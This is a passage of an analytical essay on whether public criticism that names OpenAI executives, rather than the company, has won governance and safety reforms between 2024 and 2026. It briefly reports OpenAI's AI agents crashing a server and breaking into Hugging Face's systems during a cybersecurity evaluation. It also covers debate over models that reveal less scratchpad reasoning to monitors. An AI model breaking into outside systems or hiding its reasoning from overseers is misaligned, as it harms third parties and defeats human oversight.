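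Altman and others contest parts of this. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has said the company asked Altman to choose between two jobs and did not dismiss him. Altman has said he holds no equity in OpenAI, and he denied a rumour that the restructuring would give him 7%. OpenAI declined to comment to Field on the compilation as a whole.

The publishers described the project somewhat differently. Johnston called it "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions. In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and engaged in self-dealing. Johnston's quotation in the same release is about the restructuring and does not mention Altman. Reporters could therefore find criticism of both Altman and the company in a single publication, and Nolan's article in Fortune led with the concerns about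 Altman.

### What became of the requests

The compilers asked for reforms under three headings: responsible governance, ethical leadership and shared benefits. Combined with the press release and Filonov's summary, these come to six requests. The table gives OpenAI's response to each up to September 2026.

| Request | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | OpenAI promised this in May 2025, before the compilation appeared, and wrote it into the new structure in October 2025 | 2 |
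| Keep the caps on investors' profits | OpenAI dropped them in October 2025 | 0 |
| Put the mission first | Since October 2025 directors must do so, but only in decisions on safety and security | 2 |
| Create oversight that upholds past commitments | Agreements of October 2025 let a nonprofit committee halt the release of models | 2 |
| Vet leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest | Agreements of October 2025 require a majority of independent directors, with no special test for the chief executive | 2 for the board, 0 for Altman |
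| Investigate Altman again | OpenAI has not announced a new inquiry | 0 |

All the October changes come from the agreements under which the two attorneys general allowed the restructuring. The group behind the April letter has tracked them since. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) lists 20 concessions and rates OpenAI's compliance with each. It found the company compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because it lacked evidence either way. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and two were not yet due. Because the group opposed the restructuring from the start, its five findings of compliance are more persuasive than its three findings of potential noncompliance.

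The nonprofit now has strong formal control of the company through a special class of shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. A commission convened by OpenAI also wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge, calling the technology "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, as Newsday reported. But apart from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the corporation's, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The agreements give OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but a month before the deadline it had not named one.

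The request about profit caps is the clearest failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and took their profits first. They could receive at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. Under the new structure, the nonprofit instead has about a quarter of the shares.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
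|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $125 billion |
| $1.33 trillion | $0.33 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $3 trillion | $1 trillion |

Removing the profit cap leaves the nonprofit better off unless OpenAI becomes vastly profitable, which is the case the cap was designed for. Both sides can therefore describe the change truthfully and still disagree. OpenAI stressed that a stake worth over $100 billion would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world. The Midas Project, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, replied that the caps had already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of the company's cash flows. But the caps were weaker than they looked. The compilers had found that OpenAI let them rise by 20% a year, which would increase a cap nearly 1,500-fold in 40 years.

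OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security decision, so nobody outside the company knows how broadly the rule applies. Fortune (2026) reports that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at the Fletcher School, sees a change in the wording of OpenAI's mission statement as evidence that the company chose to forgo safety for profit. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, nonetheless found that OpenAI had kept its commitment to leave the mission unchanged.

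The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of these rules. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier trouble. Not For Private Gain adds that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's case arguably the worst.

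Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. This sworn testimony does not justify level 3, a change in practice that outsiders can confirm, because he did not say which models were delayed or why, and OpenAI had already given the committee power to delay launches in September 2024. The testimony shows that the safeguard works, but not that the compilation, or even the attorneys general, improved it.

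Other developments went against the request. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. The older Preparedness Framework covers both. It also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, whereas under the newer document OpenAI only "may" seek their input. OpenAI risks penalties under Californian law if it breaks the newer, weaker document, but faces no comparable penalties for breaking the older one.

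Most of the requests in the table about structure led to a written rule, while none of those about Altman were granted. The officials who obtained the rules had power over a charity's assets and governance but not over whether its chief executive is honest, so their failure to grant the personal requests does not show that naming him failed. The board could have granted them, but it existed because an earlier attempt to remove him had failed. The compilation may have made the attorneys general firmer in the four months before they settled, but they had been in talks with OpenAI since before it appeared, and the April letter had already presented the main demand to them.

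### The New Yorker investigation

For their April 2026 article, Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal documents, whereas Johnston had gathered what others had published. Insiders told them, for example, that OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI had received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it 20%.

Much of the rest concerns Altman's character, on which the accounts conflict. In one episode, which thezvi quotes at length, Altman told Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, then senior staff at OpenAI, that an executive had informed him they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied it. A person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told the magazine that he remembered the exchange somewhat differently, and that he had accused the pair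 only of "political behavior".

Sam Altman partly accepted the general criticism. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, published by The Decoder, reports that when asked why so many safety researchers had left, he said his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work. On his changing commitments, he said that some people want a leader who is sure of what he thinks and sticks to it, but that his field changes too quickly for that. As an example of such a change, The Decoder notes that he warned in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, then a few years later gave everyone far more capable models for free. A former director judged him more harshly, describing him as eager to please and indifferent to the consequences of deceiving people.

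When accused of changing his mind, Altman defended changing one's mind, and the conversation ended there. The claim about computing power is easier to check because it involves a specific number and a promise, and OpenAI could refute it by publishing its own figures.

The article led to no visible change in who ran OpenAI. In September 2026 Altman was still chief executive and a director. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the board in July, but both also joined the corporation's board, and both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Critics who wanted more independent supervision of Altman would be unlikely to count these appointments as a response. Altman did answer the reporters' questions, which counts as a verbal response (level 1).

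Other events better explain the later changes at OpenAI. Musk's suit against Altman came to trial within weeks of the article, and the break-in at Hugging Face came in July. OpenAI said it added its new training safeguards because of the break-in and Astra's abilities. An investigation may also take longer to have an effect, by giving lawyers and legislators material they use a year later, and five months is too short to rule that out.

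### Subpoenas and threats

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI served subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents) on several nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including The Midas Project. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted to know about everyone his group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He discussed the subpoenas in November 2025 on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in an episode titled *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025).

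Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said publicly that October that several organisations had taken up Musk's cause after he sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. One subpoena recipient, the advocacy group Encode, had a visible connection to the lawsuit because it had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. The case for subpoenaing the Midas Project was weaker. Since June, the group had stated in its compilation that it had taken no money or help from Musk or any other competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI did not have to take that statement on trust, but it could have asked about funding without requesting a list of the journalists the group had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

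The subpoenas are poor evidence that naming Altman in particular provokes retaliation. The Midas Project had named him, but Encode's staff were among the people behind Not For Private Gain, which had argued about corporate law. Both groups were subpoenaed, and both had opposed a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A subpoena costs a company of OpenAI's size almost nothing, while a nonprofit with a handful of employees has to find a lawyer.

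The most serious harm from naming executives is the threat of violence against them. A few days after the New Yorker article appeared, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Altman wrote afterwards that he had brushed aside a warning that a recent article about him was making things more dangerous for him. The timing is consistent with his suspicion, but it doesn't show that the attacker had read the article. Prosecutors alleged that the attacker was motivated by a fear that AI would wipe out humanity, which someone could have without reading the article.

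An earlier threat had nothing to do with the press. In April 2025 a 35-year-old man in Florida, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a being he loved inside ChatGPT. The New York Times reported that he asked the chatbot for personal information about the company's executives and spoke of a "river of blood" in San Francisco. He died soon afterwards when he charged at police with a knife. Executives of a company this well known would face some danger even if no critic named them. It is unknown whether hostile profiles add to that danger, and two cases are too few to tell. Critics can still limit the risk without weakening their argument by writing only about what an executive did at work and leaving out where he lives.

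## Letters, resignations and pressure from staff

Farrow and Marantz could embarrass Altman, but OpenAI's researchers have more leverage because they can resign and its rivals would hire them. If naming an executive works anywhere in AI, it should work when the executive's own employees do it. Since 2024, employees have blamed a particular leader in some disputes and the company, or nobody, in others.

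### The exit agreements of May 2024

On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million.

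Altman replied on X the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not people signed. He wrote that the clause should not have been in any document and said "this is on me", though he said he had not known about it. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him, and added that staff had been rewriting the exit papers for about a month.

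On 22 May Vox published some of the documents, which showed who had signed them. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 2023, of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel a former employee's stake or stop them from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who had run human resources, had signed letters telling departing employees to give up any legal claims within 60 days or lose their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement itself. Kwon apologised and said it was his fault that the company had taken so long to notice the problem.

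The next day OpenAI began writing to former employees. It promised not to cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause also bound the company. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. This was at least a level 2 change, meaning a change to a written rule. It comes close to level 3, because former employees received the notices and could describe them to reporters.

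Altman may not have read the clause he signed, since chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers. But his signature made it harder to accept his claim that he did not know about the power it created. He plainly meets the first of Thompson's two tests, because he contributed to the outcome. People still disagree about the second, whether he acted knowingly.

The order of events gives some support to the case for naming executives. After the first report, which mostly blamed the company, Altman apologised and promised to leave people's equity alone, but former employees had to approach him individually to be released from their old agreements. The general release came a day after the signatures were published. But lawyers may have needed the few days after the first report to draft the notices, and Altman had said before the signatures were published that the company was already fixing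 its paperwork.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after that release, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements silence the people who know most about the risks. They said ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because these laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They addressed AI companies in general and blamed no executive by name.

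They made four demands, which have had very different histories.

| Demand | What companies or lawmakers have adopted |
|---|---|
| No agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no loss of equity for making it | OpenAI had already dropped its clause. Anthropic promised in October 2024 not to use such clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California's SB 53 has required an anonymous internal channel at the largest developers since January 2026. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel to its AI Office in November 2025. |
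| A culture in which staff may criticise openly, provided they protect trade secrets | Companies endorse this in words. |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No leading developer appears to have promised this. |

OpenAI replied to the letter that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 goes further by requiring a developer to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and to brief its directors every quarter. But the company still runs the channel, and the law does not provide for the independent expert body that the signatories wanted. The statute protects staff responsible for managing severe risks when they report to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It gives no comparable protection to an employee who goes to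 a newspaper.

California's governor signed SB 53 more than fifteen months after the letter, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was already writing AI safety bills when the letter appeared. The letter may have helped draw legislators' attention to whistleblowers, but it is hard to credit it with more than that.

Executives whose signatures appeared in Vox gave way within a week, while legislators slowly met some of the demands in a letter that blamed nobody in particular. This makes naming look effective, but OpenAI could give up the exit clause much more easily than it could have granted the signatories' fourth demand. By Altman's account, the company had never used its power over vested equity, so it lost nothing by giving that power up. The demand to drop the clause was also specific enough that anyone with a copy of the new papers could see whether it had been met.

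The clause was also legally weak. OpenAI was offering people something they already owned in exchange for their silence, which is a poor basis for a contract. American securities rules also forbid agreements that hinder reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements. A good lawyer might have told the company to drop the clause even if Vox had printed no names. Letting staff publish confidential information without penalty is a much bigger concession, and naming Altman would probably not have won it.

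### Greg Brockman's pledge

In 2026 OpenAI's staff confronted Greg Brockman, the company's president, over his use of his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. The group launched in August 2025 and hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent $10 million against one Senate candidate alone (Fortune, 2025). Leading the Future supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI and attacks some who do not. It says it wants federal rules and opposes only rules that would stifle innovation.

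Staff objected to this donation because it paid for attacks on politicians who were trying to write safety rules. Although a political donation is not itself a safety lapse, this one is useful evidence about naming, because the problem of many hands hardly arises when the donors are a man and his wife.

Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the group $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give the same amount in 2026. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which relays a February 2026 WIRED interview, reports that some employees already thought his political spending exceeded what the business needed. He had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump, and a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over that donation. Brockman acknowledged the internal disagreement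 and said the mission was bigger than any company.

That month Leading the Future told the New York Times that it expected the second $25 million by the end of March. Stan (2026) writes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money did not arrive in the first or second quarter.

OpenAI kept saying that Leading the Future was separate from the company, but few people in Washington believed it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten, who told OpenAI staff that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part with Brockman in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies. He has said he helped set up the group and is no longer involved.

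In May employees questioned Lehane at a meeting that one of them described as tense. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that they pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. In a statement published on 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

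Some staff were pleased with the statement. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said they could now show it to people who worked in Congress. Transformer was less impressed, because the director of a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future had told it by text message in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later said that the "corporate funders" all had a say. OpenAI denied funding or being involved with the nonprofit, and Leading the Future denied that any of its groups had ever received money from OpenAI.

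The statement contained no request to Brockman. Ten days later, he told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. He said he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

He made no public announcement, and some of his employees kept funding the other side. In mid-July WIRED reported that seven current staff had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. According to Fearn (2026), *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who had contributed $200,000. Three colleagues had given $5,000 each. Including his gifts to individual candidates and another super PAC, Cerón Uribe had spent at least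 $428,000. He said the decision was easy because Guardrails was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires.

The New York Times reported Brockman's message on 30 September. Two days later, Semafor published Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), which is based on internal Slack messages. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), which relays Semafor's report, describes a wave of anger among engineers and researchers. They warned management that the super PAC was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic.

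### His name or their leaving

The missed payment complicates the story of a staff revolt, because the second $25 million was already overdue when employees confronted Lehane in May. The meeting did not start the delay, though it could have turned a late payment into a decision not to pay. Brockman may have had doubts since the winter, when QuitGPT was attacking him and colleagues were uneasy, or the delay may have had an ordinary financial cause. The gifts to Guardrails are an even weaker explanation for his decision, because WIRED reported them about a month after his message. Some of them appear in filings that run to the end of June, so the donors may have decided to give before he wrote, but there is no sign that he knew.

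Brockman's choice of audience is more informative. If public embarrassment had moved him, he would have had good reason to announce the decision publicly and take credit for it. Instead he told his staff, and the public did not find out for more than three months. His message was also about the company and its employees, and did not complain that he had been treated unfairly. He may have had other reasons for discretion, such as not wanting to offend Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and is the super PAC's other main backer. Still, the message reads like an attempt to calm employees.

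OpenAI had good reason to want calm among its staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after AI researchers has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Losing even one of them to Anthropic could therefore cost OpenAI more than Brockman had promised to Leading the Future.

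Staff also seem to have changed OpenAI's policy that spring without naming anyone. The company had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, and employees told it they were disappointed. Within weeks it had dropped the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, according to Transformer. Employees got their way on this company policy at about the same time as they did on Brockman's personal donation to the super PAC, which suggests that their ability to leave had more effect than the use of his name. OpenAI, however, told Curi through a spokesperson that its policy changes are ultimately driven by how quickly its own technology is advancing.

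Naming Brockman probably still mattered, because OpenAI could truthfully say that it had given the super PAC nothing. Employees who complained about OpenAI's links to the group received a statement denying any, and only Brockman could withhold the second $25 million. Fear of losing staff probably made him give way, but if the complaint had not named him, OpenAI's statement of 1 June might have ended the matter.

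Other people claimed the credit. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that "the pressure is working" and pointed to his side's efforts to make the super PAC toxic to Democrats, as Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Another possible explanation is a general retreat from political spending. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that Meta took back $25 million from its own political groups in July and August and would describe this only as "adjustments". If two donors cut their spending by the same amount within a few months, they may have been responding to the same change in political conditions. But Meta withdrew its money after Brockman wrote to his staff, and its reasons are unknown.

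Brockman's concession also saved him $25 million, though it may have lost him influence with Leading the Future and its other backers. The hypothetical executive who preferred to deflect, by contrast, faced an expensive fix. The concession on exit agreements cost little too. Neither concession shows much about what a named executive would do if staff asked him for something expensive, such as delaying a profitable model.

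### The first $25 million

Leading the Future kept the money Brockman had given before his decision. It had received $75.8 million by the end of June, about a third of it from the Brockmans and nearly all the rest from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. A second gift would have brought the total to about $100 million, so Brockman withheld about a quarter of what the group might have had.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June, although groups that favoured AI safeguards had spent $19 million supporting him. But the winner then promised to pursue the same agenda on AI as Bores, according to Fortune (2026). By late October the group was trying to influence at least 48 races for Congress, according to Reuters' *OpenAI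 president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Brockman had by then signed the White House Accord on OpenAI's behalf and promised to work with independent auditors.

Meta's refunds show that a donor can sometimes get political money back, at least from groups it set up itself. No report says that Brockman asked for a refund. His decision is a level 3 change on the scale of responses, because election filings will show whether he gives again. The change is narrow, because the words "at this time" leave him free to donate next year.

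By some measures, the super PAC Leading the Future changed more than its donor did. After spending millions to defeat Bores, it endorsed the New York law he had co-written. Its nonprofit affiliate endorsed the Illinois bill that OpenAI had come to support, but only after it passed. Transformer noted that these shifts followed OpenAI's own. The super PAC had several reasons to soften its message before an election, and it kept backing candidates opposed to strict regulation.

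### Resignations that blame a culture

Staff who leave can say more than those who only threaten to. Jan Leike, who had led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His criticism was of the company, because he did not say which leader had refused which request.

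Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The board formed its Safety and Security Committee before the end of the month. Leike's resignation may have been a cause, but he published his criticism on the day that Vox reported the exit agreements, so the board was dealing with two scandals at once. It is also doubtful that the committee addressed his complaint, because he wanted more attention and computing power for safety research, and OpenAI had by then dissolved the team his complaint was about. When David Robinson resigned in 2026, he also blamed a culture.

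An executive can easily accept criticism of a company's culture, because agreeing doesn't commit him to anything in particular. Leike's remark about computing power was a stronger criticism, because OpenAI had promised his team a specific share of it. It would have been harder for an executive to agree politely with his post if it had said how much the team received and who decided on that amount.

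Outsiders sometimes attribute a departure to an executive whom the departing employee did not name. When OpenAI co-founder John Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, some people on social media speculated that Altman was the reason for the recent departures, Fortune (2024) reported. Schulman had said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He also said that he was not leaving because of a lack of support, and that the company's leaders had been keen to invest in the field. He may have been polite, but counting his departure as a protest against Altman means disregarding his stated reasons.

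### The Markov declaration

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to Anthropic, blamed Altman directly in a court document. He was one of twelve former OpenAI staff who asked in April 2025 to share their concerns with the judge in Musk's case against the restructuring, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. In a declaration filed with the request, Markov called Altman a person of low integrity and accused him of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Altman has maintained since May 2024 that he did not know the agreements contained the equity clause.

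Markov's declaration shows that naming a person can still matter after a company has fixed the original lapse. OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements almost a year earlier, so there was nothing left to demand about them. Markov used the episode to argue that a court should not rely on assurances from OpenAI's leaders about the company's mission. He wrote that the company had used its charter, which sets out this mission, as a smokescreen to attract idealistic staff.

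A court declaration is more credible than a post on X because people who make false statements in one risk prosecution for perjury. But Markov was working for a rival, and he could testify more easily to what Altman told employees than to what Altman knew. He was criticizing Altman to a judge, and he and the other eleven wanted the judge to keep the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI abandoned its plan to remove that control in May 2025, about three weeks later. "Not For Private Gain" had made the same demand to the attorneys general without accusing Altman of anything. Both approaches preceded the reversal by a few weeks, so the dates don't show that the personal accusation added anything.

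### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 staff at several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. It blamed no individual and asked nothing of the signatories' employers. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher, described it as a petition to the US government. She counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading developers. thezvi quotes this estimate, which is Wang's alone, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

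The signatories had a reason to appeal to an authority above their employers. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is the argument Anthropic gave for weakening its own policy. Blaming Altman or Amodei would not have solved that problem, and it might have put off potential signatories who liked their boss and wanted him to have less freedom to race.

The government did not do what they asked. At the end of September Trump met leading AI executives and said the industry should police itself. The employers moved somewhat further, although the letter had asked nothing of them. In early September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Within days Amodei and Altman had both publicly supported pacing and promised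 to let in independent evaluators.

The letter and the resignation came just after the public learned how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coxon called METR's account of the break-in a "holy s—" moment, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The letter and the resignation may have mattered mainly because executives already needed to show concern. Even so, Coxon's attack on his company's safety practices and a letter that attacked nobody were followed by promises that went further than anything staff had obtained by naming a person.

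### The removal of three safety researchers

Soon afterwards, around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The dispute began with the scratchpad, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Researchers read this text to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. All three people dismissed had been warning colleagues about new designs in which models would write down less of their reasoning. In August Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build models whose scratchpads people cannot see. Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss this with Ryan Greenblatt, then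 of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and had sent him a version without company secrets.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. The company then opened an investigation into the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article.

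Some of the researchers had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to disappear. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak says disappearing messages are ordinary good practice in Silicon Valley. Wang said the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to in her conduct.

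OpenAI's research leaders defended the firings in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the researchers had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. That policy is normal and often proper, but it prevents outsiders from testing the most serious accusation.

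The three researchers had by then published a letter to the board and OpenAI's safety bodies. In the parts quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they do not accuse any executive by name. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its researchers continue talking openly with the rest of the field, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

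Others focused on Altman. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, said that he calls for slower development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. No one has publicly reported that Altman made the decision, so she was holding him responsible for his company's actions. OpenAI's leaders answered the researchers' letter in detail and said they agreed with its recommendations. That is a level 1 response, and it was easy to give because, as thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed support for such requests whether or not it meant to grant them.

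OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors partly meet the first request. However, the company had promised them before the dismissals, and it said in a statement on 9 October that it was already finalising contracts. The letter may have made backing out more awkward.

The dismissals may have weakened the pressure that seems to have worked on Brockman. Korbak says the three researchers have heard from former colleagues who say they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. OpenAI says it encourages both. Clear written rules on contact with outside safety organisations would let employees know what is allowed and let outsiders check whether the company was keeping its word.

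## Lawsuits and official inquiries that name executives

OpenAI could keep its reasons for dismissing the three researchers private because nobody could force it to disclose them. A judge can order a company to hand over documents, and a government can threaten to legislate. OpenAI has faced both kinds of pressure over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the dates are clear enough that we can compare what critics won from the company with what they won from Altman.

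### From a closed account to a new rule

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence for human review. About a dozen employees read them and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). The company's leaders decided against it, applying what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it found only after the shooting.

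After the shooting on 10 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported the employees' debate, and Canada's federal government summoned OpenAI's executives, who met four ministers on 24 February. Two days later OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence. She said that OpenAI had made its criteria for telling the police more flexible, to cover users who pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June if the new criteria had applied then. She did not say who had decided against reporting it.

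O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, refer distressed users to local services, and get better at catching people who return after a ban.

This was a level 2 change, meaning a change to a written rule or commitment. Outsiders can't see which conversations OpenAI's reviewers pass to the police, so they can't confirm that the looser criteria are in use. The Next Web noted that the changes were voluntary and that OpenAI could reverse them at any time. Solomon said the changes did not go far enough.

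O'Leary's account suggests that the ministers were responsible for only some of these changes. She wrote that OpenAI had brought in mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. Her letter came only sixteen days after the shooting, so at least part of the work on the new rule probably began before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem. The ministers deserve more credit for the police contacts, because O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was setting these up at their request.

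### Altman's apology

On 9 March the parents of a girl critically wounded in the shooting sued OpenAI, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The next day Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that Altman had agreed to work on an apology with the province and the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. She wanted it to be "sensitive and appropriate" and could not say when it would come, according to Depner (2026).

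Altman's written apology took another six weeks. He dated the letter 23 April, and Premier Eby posted it online the next day. In the letter, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman apologizes for not alerting police*, Altman said he had spoken to Eby and the mayor and they had agreed on a public apology. He promised to keep working with all levels of government to prevent a similar tragedy. The Next Web pointed out that he made no specific policy commitment and did not mention that employees had recommended a report. Eby called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient.

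The order of events fits the theory that pressure on the company changed the rule, while naming Altman produced only words. Neither the apology nor the suits that named Altman, the first of which came in late April, can have caused the new criteria, because the criteria came earlier.

But the order of events is not enough to establish the theory. Ministers asked the company for new practices, while provincial officials asked Altman for an apology, and each group got roughly what it had asked for. O'Leary had already announced the rule change, so nobody tested whether Altman would have made it if critics who named him had demanded it. The ministers could also propose legislation, which most of OpenAI's critics cannot do. That power may explain their success better than their choice to address the company rather than its chief executive.

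The case modestly supports the view that a named executive will make a statement when critics ask him for one. It gives less support to the view that pressure on the company produced the rule, because much of the work on the rule seems to have been done before the pressure began.

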